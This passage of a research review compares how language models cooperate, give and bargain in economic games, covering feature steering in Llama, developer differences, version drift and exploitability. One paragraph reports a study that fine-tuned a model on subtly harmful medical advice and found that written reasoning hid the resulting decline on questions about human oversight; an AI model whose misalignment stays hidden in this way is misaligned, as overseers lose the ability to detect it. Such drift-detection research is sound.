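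Llama gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt described it as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt described it as "selfish". With neither word in the prompt, it gave 46.4%, almost as much as with "generous". The researchers then selected the 2,048 features, out of more than eight million, most closely tied to the difference between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts. Each feature also had to differ in the same direction across eight reworded pairs of these prompts.

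To test whether these features affected giving, the researchers replaced their activity under one prompt with the activity recorded under the other. The largest effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on tasks requiring several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics problems. Giving those features their "selfish" values lowered the generous player's gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the personas. The same change to 327 features linked to quicker judgments lowered it by 1.0 point. As a control, the researchers also changed a random set of the same size from the remaining candidates, which lowered the gift by only 0.6 points even though those features also differed between the two prompts.

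Features that promoted words like "split" and "equal" were mostly in the group linked to reasoning. This counts against the theory that models share by habit and that reasoning overrides the habit, but the evidence is limited because Llama had to answer with a single number and could not write out any reasoning.

### One direction in several games

The researchers next combined the 655 features in the reasoning and quick-judgment groups into a single direction, v, and added it to the model's activity:

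h′ = h + α · v

A positive α pushes the model towards its generous state and a negative α towards its selfish one. With a neutral dictator-game prompt, positive values moved gifts towards an equal split and negative values towards zero.

The same direction also worked in other games without further adjustment. As an investor in the trust game, Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game rose and fell in the same way. Steering barely changed the answers to three short arithmetic puzzles, so it did not alter every number the model wrote.

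These results show much more consistent transfer than Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning did, and suggest that Llama uses some of the same internal features in all these games. But those features may represent something simpler than concern for others. In every game, the model answered with one number, and a higher number meant giving, contributing or sending more. The selected features included some that promoted "50" and "split" and others that promoted "zero". A direction that makes "about half" more likely and "nothing" less likely would produce the same pattern, and would have little effect on puzzles with other kinds of answers.

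The responder's decision in the ultimatum game gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Positive steering was meant to make Llama more generous, but it raised the lowest offer the model would accept, so Llama demanded more for itself. Neither pure altruism nor a general wish to please the other player could explain this. A commitment to fairness could, but so could a preference for numbers near half.

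One way to test this would be to ask the model how much it keeps, since its answer in all the dictator prompts was the amount for the other player. Negative steering should push the amount kept towards 100 if the direction represents selfishness, but lower it if the direction merely favors "zero". Steering Llama's base model in the same way would help show whether the direction existed before post-training or developed during it.

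## Differences between developers

If one tendency influences a model's choices in many games, as the steering experiment on Llama partly suggested, then models that cooperate readily should also trust others, offer fair splits and bargain gently. Affonso looked for this consistency in 51,906 trials of 38 games, played by 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The models played alike in some kinds of game and very differently in others.

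### Who played whom

Most of the games last ten rounds. The prompt describes the payoffs in words, lists all earlier moves and gives the total number of rounds, so the model can always identify the last round. There is no system prompt, and the options have the neutral, shuffled labels described earlier.

The cooperation rate is an average over ten of the games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. In the other three, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, split a restaurant bill equally, or decide whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when fewer than 60% of people go. The bar game has no obviously cooperative option, so the rate is a rough measure of cooperation.

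Sixteen of the models, most of them small, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five trials per combination. The other nine, larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played only the fixed programs, with one trial per combination. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed programs, including grim trigger, which cooperated until its opponent defected and then defected in every later round.

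### How much the developer explains

The models were similar in coordination and strategic depth but differed widely in how often they cooperated. They coordinated with a partner at rates between 0.62 and 0.85, and scored between 0.54 and 0.90 for strategic depth in games such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, and works out to about 0.52 for cooperation.

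The table gives the plain average of the rates for each developer's models. Affonso reports slightly lower averages for the three largest groups. The trust index comes from the trust games and runs from 0 to 1.

| Developer | Models | Average cooperation | Range | Trust index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 60% | 39–72% | 0.57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49% | – | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 38% | – | 0.50 |
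| Google | 6 | 35% | 8–57% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 34% | 31–37% | 0.41 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 30% | 2–54% | 0.40 |
| Meta | 1 | 20% | – | 0.59 |

Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation does. The published tables don't break down the variation, but in a rough calculation from the 25 models' cooperation rates, product tier predicts cooperation about as well as the developer does. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, but randomly reassigned developer labels would still account for about 25% on average. Splitting the models by tier, into the nine larger ones and the other sixteen, accounts for about 36%, while a random split of the same sizes would account for only 4%.

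Anthropic's models also differed from one another. The four larger ones cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, but the two small ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, cooperated just under 40% of the time. Among the sixteen models in the first group, Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%), GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) and Qwen 3.5 Flash (49.4%) all cooperated more than Haiku. Anthropic's models cooperated most only among the larger models, where the other five ranged from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison among larger models is fairer because all nine faced the same programs.

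Part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's large and small models may come from their opponents. Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in about 72% of rounds and Haiku's in about 50%, and both models mostly cooperated only after the other player had. If each model had responded as it did in the experiment but faced opponents that cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, a gap of 12 points. This correction probably goes too far, since Opus's own cooperation kept some of the opposing programs cooperating, but the raw gap still overstates the difference between the models.

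### Is alignment training the cause?

Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation mainly to the developers' alignment methods, and suggests that Anthropic's constitutional AI creates stronger and more consistent habits than other developers' RLHF. The main evidence is the wording of 41,520 pieces of the models' written reasoning. Affonso scored each model from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that it writes more like its developer's other models than like those of other companies. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60. Anthropic's models also mentioned "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as the rest. With Anthropic's models excluded, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different ones.

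Anthropic's models write about these games in a similar way. This includes the two Haiku models, which have positive scores but cooperate far less than the larger models. Whatever gives the family its common vocabulary is therefore not enough to produce high cooperation. The contrast between constitutional AI and RLHF doesn't explain much about the other developers either, since cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models alone and shifts sharply from one version to the next within a family.

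Developers also differ in the text they train on, the size of their models and how much reasoning training they add. Affonso observed none of these and acknowledges that the data aren't enough to identify the cause. To isolate the effect of alignment training, a developer would have to train the same base model with two different alignment methods and have both resulting models play the games.

### Three patterns in the last round

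People still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in an announced last round, where a selfish player would always defect. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, for the nine models whose round-by-round results Affonso published.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
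| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The first three models still cooperated in most of their last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more often than not through round 9 and then always defected. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected from the start. Affonso presents these as three strategic personalities, but they don't closely match the developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, and GPT-4.1 dropped almost as steeply as Gemini 3 Pro.

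Affonso interprets the first pattern as a sign that these Claude models value cooperation in itself. The 57% probably understates how cooperative they are with a friendly partner, because it includes games against programs that had been defecting. However, Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, so it may not have taken the end of the game into account. Affonso concedes that the experiment can't rule this out.

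Other experiments make it more plausible that a model can look loyal in the last round because it doesn't take the ending into account. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told models that a prisoner's dilemma would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round. Only GPT-5 defected in round 10, and it did so in every game. Last-round cooperation is therefore not unique to Anthropic's models. The main experiment's prompts asked for a single letter with no explanation, and the cooperative option was always L, so a habit of repeating the first option could have contributed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no backward induction in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The smaller ones gave the same response whether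 or not the game had a known end.

### Other studies, other rankings

Llama 3.3 70B shows how much a model's place in a ranking can depend on the experiment. It cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, but always cooperated in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. It also always cooperated in the two-player dilemma in Liu and colleagues' *The Memory Curse* when it answered without written reasoning. Only Affonso shuffled the labels, which may account for some of the difference.

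In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four models and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in between. This seems to contradict Affonso's ranking directly, but the experiment measured something different. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into programs. The programs then competed in a simulated population of 12 players, in which successful attitudes spread until only one was left.

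A model counts as cooperative in this experiment if its cooperative strategies beat its aggressive ones. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies defected almost constantly and earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Its cooperative rating therefore reflects how badly its aggressive strategies did and does not establish that the model prefers to cooperate. The ranking also changes with the prompt. In balanced populations with the basic prompt, aggressive strategies won only 2% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same as for Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the developer correlated most strongly with the outcome but warns against treating it as the cause, partly because each model also wrote the code for its own strategies.

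Older comparisons also disagree. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Gemini as a ruthless exploiter and Anthropic's model as extremely forgiving, with OpenAI's in between. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a donation experiment in which Claude ranked first, Gemini second and GPT last.

Differences between developers can disappear in one-shot dilemmas. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models from seven developers, and all except GPT-4o defected almost every time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The models' behavior diverged only when the researchers told them how similar the other player was. Six switched to full cooperation as the stated similarity rose to 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 70% cooperation at 80% similarity, then fell back to zero. In their reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best choice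 for themselves and rarely mentioned the combined payoff.

The size of the payoffs also affects how models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same factor, which shouldn't change a rational player's choice. The models changed their behavior anyway, but in such different ways that the overall effect was small. A ranking of models at one scale may therefore not hold at another.

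### A group that pays when nothing is at stake

High contributions don't always help anyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared one model from each of five developers in a game modeled on climate policy. Each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raises less than 120 units in total, an equal share of 20 per player, everyone loses their remaining money with a known probability.

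The table gives the average total contribution per player when copies of the same model played together. The last column comes from neutrally worded prompts, which stated that only the player's own payoff mattered.

| Model | 10% or 90% risk | No risk | No risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
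| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

When there was some risk, the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models contributed almost exactly an equal share of the target. When there was no risk, four of the five models still contributed, even though contributing costs the player money and benefits nobody. Concern for the group can't explain this, but the models may have divided the target by the number of players. Most of the models stopped contributing once the prompt stated a selfish goal.

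Grok contributed the most, but it kept contributing after the group had reached the target, so its players ended with an expected 5 units each, compared with 20 for Gemini's. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups made up only of Gemini players always succeeded, but Qwen's habit cut this to 11 of 30 games in groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player.

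### Cooperation, fairness and bargaining as one trait

Some of Affonso's results fit a general prosocial trait. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest trust index (0.03) and the lowest cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest trust index (0.66) and cooperated 70.4% of the time. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% in ultimatum games, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. GPT-5 mini cooperated only 6.3% of the time, which is consistent with its very low ultimatum offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment.

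Llama 3.3 70B is an exception, since its trust index was slightly above Anthropic's average although it cooperated only a third as often. Claude Opus doesn't fit the pattern well either, because a version that may have been Opus 4.5 gave away just 3% in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game. Opus 4.5's cooperation in repeated games may therefore depend on the other player's ability to respond, which the recipient in a dictator game lacks.

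Affonso also argues that cooperation is separate from toughness in bargaining. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand part of 100 tokens. Both receive their demands if the total is 100 or less, and otherwise get nothing. In matches between models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and Affonso reports that more cooperative models did not demand less.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Only the sixteen models in the first group played one another, and none cooperated more than 57% of the time, so the matches don't include the models that cooperated about 70% of the time. Even a selfish player also has a good reason to ask for about half in this game. Affonso separately reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some link after all.

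*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain negotiations, supports the separation better. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 bargained over how to divide the gains from a trade, and Gemini took 54% as the buyer and 57% as the seller. The same model cooperated 56% of the time in Affonso's games, so a fairly cooperative model can also win the larger share in a negotiation. But its advantage may not hold against every opponent. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got only 38%.

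Cooperation and trust seem to go together in some models, but the link is too weak to treat a cooperation rate as a measure of general kindness. Models do have habits that carry over between situations. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, used the behavior of seven frontier models in 5 to 10 scenarios to predict how each would behave in new ones. The predictions explained about half of the variation on average. The models differed in both the kind and the strength of their habits, and the same instruction to be "rational" shifted the behavior of different model families in opposite directions.

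## Changes from one model version to the next

A model's behavior may be consistent across games but still change from one version to the next. Affonso compared successive versions of models from three developers. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Anthropic's four larger models stayed within 2.5 points of one another.

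### Comparing models of the same size

The OpenAI series falls from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Two of these four drops, which account for 28 of the 49 percentage points, are between a Mini model and the smaller Nano model of the same generation, though Affonso treats the whole series as a decline across generations.

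The table compares each model only with others of its own size. The last column estimates how often each model would have cooperated if its opponents had cooperated half the time. This is the same rough correction used for Claude Opus and Haiku above.

| Product line | Cooperation rate by version | With equally cooperative opponents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% | 43%, 34%, 7% |
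| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% | 20%, 2% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% | 37%, 18%, 35% |
| Google Flash | 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% | 9%, 33%, 42% |
| Google Pro | 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% | 40%, 32% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% | 49%, 48% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% | 47%, 49% |

OpenAI's Mini models became much less cooperative, and most of the change came with GPT-5 Mini. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 63%, and GPT-5 Mini 11%.

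Among the full-size models, GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 cooperated nearly as often as GPT-4.1, and their 95% intervals overlap (45% to 62% for GPT-4.1 and 40% to 57% for GPT-5.4). Affonso describes GPT-5.4 as a partial recovery from the collapse of GPT-5 Mini and Nano. That comparison again mixes model sizes, and the larger models faced different opponents.

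From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, defection nearly doubled, from 50% to 94%, and cooperation fell about eightfold. Affonso warns that an organization replacing the older model with the newer one would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

Google's Flash models became more cooperative with each generation, though the correction reduces the total rise from 48 points to about 33. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2% cooperation rate as evidence that the increase extends beyond Flash. But the study included no earlier Pro model to compare it with, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The correction removes more than half of that drop.

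Anthropic's models were stable on average, but the evidence covers only one version change, from 4.5 to 4.6. Sonnet cooperated much more in the last round after that change, which a customer who cares about how a negotiation ends would notice.

Other researchers have also found large changes between versions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that Llama 2 cooperated more than people do and forgave occasional defections, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. But the same version can behave consistently in different laboratories. De Melo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners through the final round, which is consistent with Affonso's result for that model. In De Melo's experiment, GPT-5.2 reliably defected at the end.

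### Are models becoming more human?

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) argues that newer models bargain more like people. Gu repeated Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, using the same range of sums and pairings of humans and AI models. All five offered between 30% and 47% of the sum, close to the 40% that people offer on average. Earlier, GPT-5 mini had offered next to nothing, while Mistral 7B and the small Llama had given away well over half.

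Every chatbot offered human responders 4 to 25 percentage points more than it offered machines. Each also demanded a minimum that was 11 to 26 points higher when it acted for a human. Gu argues that "successive rounds" of RLHF produce these patterns by leading a model to behave as if it were human.

Testing that explanation would require several versions of one model, from before and after each additional round of RLHF. Gu instead compares two different sets of products. Araujo and Uhlig's two most generous models were also their smallest, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, and Gu's five chatbots include no successor to either. Without those two and GPT-5 mini, Araujo and Uhlig's averages already ranged from 23% to 44%. The narrower range could therefore come from the choice of models, and the experiment can't show whether RLHF contributed.

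One of Araujo and Uhlig's findings held up in the new set. All five chatbots gave up a large part of the payoff they could have earned, between 25% and 63%.

Two versions may give the same amount for different reasons. An ordinary dictator game, in which every dollar given is worth a dollar to the recipient, can't separate these motives. In *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) varied how much each donated dollar was worth. Suppose the player has $10 and the recipient gets $3 for every dollar given. A player who wants equal outcomes gives $2.50, which leaves both with $7.50. An altruist may give more than usual because each dollar does more good, and a player who picks half because it is the obvious number still gives $5. Dodivers and Rafaï concluded that ChatGPT-3.5 was picking an obvious number, while altruism explained ChatGPT-4o's choices better than a dislike of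 inequality did.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Developers also change models without renaming them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. GPT-4 declined partly because it responded less to requests for step-by-step reasoning.

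Dated versions of the same model can also behave differently in games. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) assigned GPT models an altruistic role and paired them with scripted partners. Earlier versions cooperated less when the partner was uncooperative, but a later version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, found that a model's behavior changed within days, although its name in the system stayed the same. They asked models whether to give part of their money to a partner. When the model knew nothing about the partner, its rate of giving rose from roughly 60% to 93%. Most of the study's conditions had only 24 decisions. With samples that small, chance would rarely produce a 33-point jump, but the true change could be anywhere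 from about 10 to 55 points.

The direction of the effects varied less between versions than the amount given. When Wu and Xiao repeated their tests on other versions, a report that the current partner had kept an earlier donation still reduced giving, in five of the six models they tested. A report about somebody else still made no detectable difference. Other effects were less stable. For instance, one version responded strongly when the prompt gave the share of participants who had complained about the partner, and another didn't respond.

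A developer can alter a model's behavior without retraining it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same moral dilemmas in June and August under the same model identifier. The effect of answer order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1, though that estimate comes from only 11 matched groups of questions. The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, rather than whether it approved, was −0.273 both times. Averaging the two effects would have understated the change in the first and wrongly suggested that the second had changed too.

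Huang concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights stay the same. The software around a model routes requests and controls when the model refuses and how much it reasons. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. It also began to refuse two dilemmas about animals that it had answered before. Since reasoning can change how often a model cooperates, an adjustment like this could also change how it plays games.

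*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found an even larger change in long conversations with users. It tested two OpenAI models in early October and compared the results with another benchmark's, published in mid-August. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same, but the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed in ChatGPT-5. Differences in how the two tests were run might explain part of the reversal, but only if they affected ChatGPT-5 and not ChatGPT-4o.

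### Separating the causes

A new version usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. Each possible cause calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| New training text | Base models trained on the old and new text, then given identical post-training |
| Changed rewards | One base model given the old and the new preference training |
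| Reasoning training | Checkpoints from just before and just after that stage |
| Size | Several sizes trained on the same text with the same rewards |
| System prompt | One version tested with and without the prompt |
| Software around the model | The same weights on the developer's servers and on the researcher's own |

The first two comparisons require control over training, so for commercial models only the developer can make them. The developer would also need to repeat each training run, because two runs of the same recipe may produce models that cooperate at different rates.

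Researchers outside the developer can partly isolate the effect of model size. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, all with reasoning switched off. It estimates that the largest has 1.1 trillion parameters and Mini 94 billion. This design keeps generation and reasoning mode constant, but OpenAI may have trained the three sizes on different text or with different rewards.

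Affonso used no system prompt, so changes in the developer's standing instructions probably didn't cause the trends in that study. Reasoning is a more plausible cause of the drop in cooperation at GPT-5 Mini, because GPT-5 Mini reasons before it answers and GPT-4.1 Mini does not. Running GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting would help test this. If cooperation stayed low, reasoning training could still be the cause, because it may also have changed how the model answers with little reasoning.

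Hidden instructions are a bigger problem when researchers use a developer's command-line program instead of connecting to the model directly. Huang intercepted the requests these programs send and found that Anthropic's program added a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools. With every option for removing such text turned on, it still added a few hundred characters. Wu and Xiao used such programs for three of their six models, so a program update could also explain a change in giving.

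### Checking a new version

A researcher who reruns an old experiment has to keep the prompt exactly the same. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve downloadable models and found that swapping the order of two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, more than any change between versions in Affonso's data. Superficial changes of this kind moved behavior in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes that gave the models different information or instructions, such as a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111.

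The researcher also needs to know how much an unchanged model varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes first sampling the same model twice. Any difference between the two samples is noise, and a new version must differ by more than that to count as changed. The researcher then retrains a model by known amounts to find the smallest shift the test can detect. If a later comparison finds no change, the researcher reports how large a change the test could have missed.

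For games, this means having the old version play twice and the new version once, all in the same week. Smaller changes take more decisions to detect. About 13 independent one-shot decisions per version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 6%, the size of the drop from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes nearly 400 per version. Ten rounds against one opponent provide less information than ten independent decisions, because each choice depends on what happened before.

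Kaplan's experiments also give a reason to test with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until the harmful share of the training advice reached 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A customer who turned reasoning off to save money could therefore see behavior that a test with reasoning on had missed. Both of Kaplan's models are small, and the tests didn't include economic games.

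The cooperation rate reported in an older study is the result least likely to apply to a current model. A finding that one condition raises or lowers cooperation is more likely to apply, particularly if it has already held in several versions. Researchers who use downloadable models can rerun the original weights to tell a change in the model from a mistake in the new experiment. With a commercial model, they can't do this once the developer withdraws the old version.

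Companies that replace the model behind an agent should also test the new model with the partners it will have in deployment. In the climate game run by Huynh and colleagues, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 each contributed about an equal share of the target when they played only with each other, and so did copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Mixed groups were less reliable. Groups with five Haiku players and one Luna player reached the target in 97% of games, but groups with one Haiku player and five Luna players reached it in only 53%.

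## When a cooperative model meets a player who takes advantage

A model that cooperates with friendly partners may stop when a partner takes advantage of it, or it may keep cooperating and lose money. An overall cooperation rate can't show which, so researchers also measure how a model responds to its partner's last move. Reciprocation is the chance that the model cooperates after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected.

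### What a constant defector earns

Suppose the partner defects in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After the first round, a model with forgiveness f cooperates in a share f of the rounds and gets nothing in them. In the other rounds both players defect and get 1 point each. The averages per round are:

- model: f × 0 + (1 − f) × 1 = 1 − f
- partner: f × 5 + (1 − f) × 1 = 1 + 4f

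With f at 0.1, the model earns 0.9 and the partner 1.4.

This partner might still have done better by cooperating. Against a model with reciprocation r and forgiveness f, a partner averages 3r points per round by always cooperating and 1 + 4f by always defecting. A model that reciprocates cooperation 90% of the time can still be hard to exploit. If it forgives 5% of defections, a constant cooperator scores 2.7 points per round and a constant defector scores 1.2.

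### Reciprocation and forgiveness in 25 models

Affonso calculated both rates for 25 models, pooling results across ten games and all opponents, and described four types. Strict reciprocators usually repay cooperation and seldom forgive defection. Grudge-holders also repay cooperation but forgive less than 3% of defections. Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate, whatever the partner does. An anti-reciprocator cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation. A longer list adds moderate and weak reciprocators.

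The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to some of these rates. They are only illustrations, because the ten games had different payoffs.

| Model | Type | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Constant cooperator earns | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict reciprocator | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Grudge-holder | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
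| GPT-4o Mini | Moderate reciprocator | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Moderate reciprocator | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Ministral 14B | Moderate reciprocator | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Anti-reciprocator | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Unconditional defector | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.32 | 1.11 |

The most cooperative models are not the easiest to exploit. A player who always defects would earn the most against Ministral, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, which all cooperate much less overall than Claude Opus. Across all 25 models, the correlation between forgiveness and the overall cooperation rate is close to zero (about −0.08).

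Affonso points out that any opponent could exploit Llama 3.3 70B after learning that defecting brings more cooperation. This apparent reward for defecting may partly come from combining the games. If Llama happened to cooperate more in the games where its opponents defected more, it would seem to reward defection in the combined figures even if it never did so within a single game.

The line between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro about 5 of 181, yet they are classified as different types. A low forgiveness rate doesn't show that a model holds a grudge, since a tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection but cooperates again as soon as its partner does. Identifying a grudge would require checking whether the model keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation.

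### Cooperative models in hostile tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros put models into seven evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and collected 31,949 decisions. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. In each of five phases, every player met every other player, then high scorers gained copies and low scorers lost them. The researchers prompted the models to maximize their total score and told them the probability that a match would end after each round.

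The chance that a match ends after each round determines whether cooperation can earn more points than defection. If it is 25%, a match lasts four rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates then averages 12 points per match, while one who always defects averages 8. If the chance is 75%, a match lasts only 1.33 rounds on average, and the cooperator averages 4 points while the defector averages 5.33.

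In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time and died out by the third phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o mini lost because it cooperated in the first round, not because it was forgiving, since most matches ended before it had anything to forgive. Gemini's success depended on having cooperators to exploit. By the end, the only other survivors were copies of a program that opens with defection, so players earned 1 point each in nearly every round.

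GPT-4o mini's written explanations suggest that it cooperated more out of poor judgment about the match's length than out of generosity. In one, it noted the 75% chance of the match ending but still cooperated to build trust in case the match continued. In a coded sample of explanations from this tournament, Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 146 of 148 and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In one of the rare cases where Gemini chose to cooperate, its explanation mistakenly gave the expected match length as four rounds.

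OpenAI's models did reasonably well when matches were longer. When each round had a 10% chance of ending the match, GPT-4o mini went from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost ground in the tournament with a 25% chance, but their population counts show two copies throughout. The evidence that constant cooperation is disastrous therefore comes from a single run with one small model.

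Newer models seem harder to exploit in this way. The three reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested rarely cooperated with a partner programmed to exploit them. But Claude kept cooperating with the generous partner through the last round, so de Melo and colleagues warn that an opponent who knows which model it faces could time a defection to take advantage of this. In their game, a player who cooperated for 19 rounds and then defected against Claude would end with 102 points to Claude's 97, compared with 100 each if both had cooperated throughout. The loss is small here, but it could be large in a deal where most of the money changes hands at the end.

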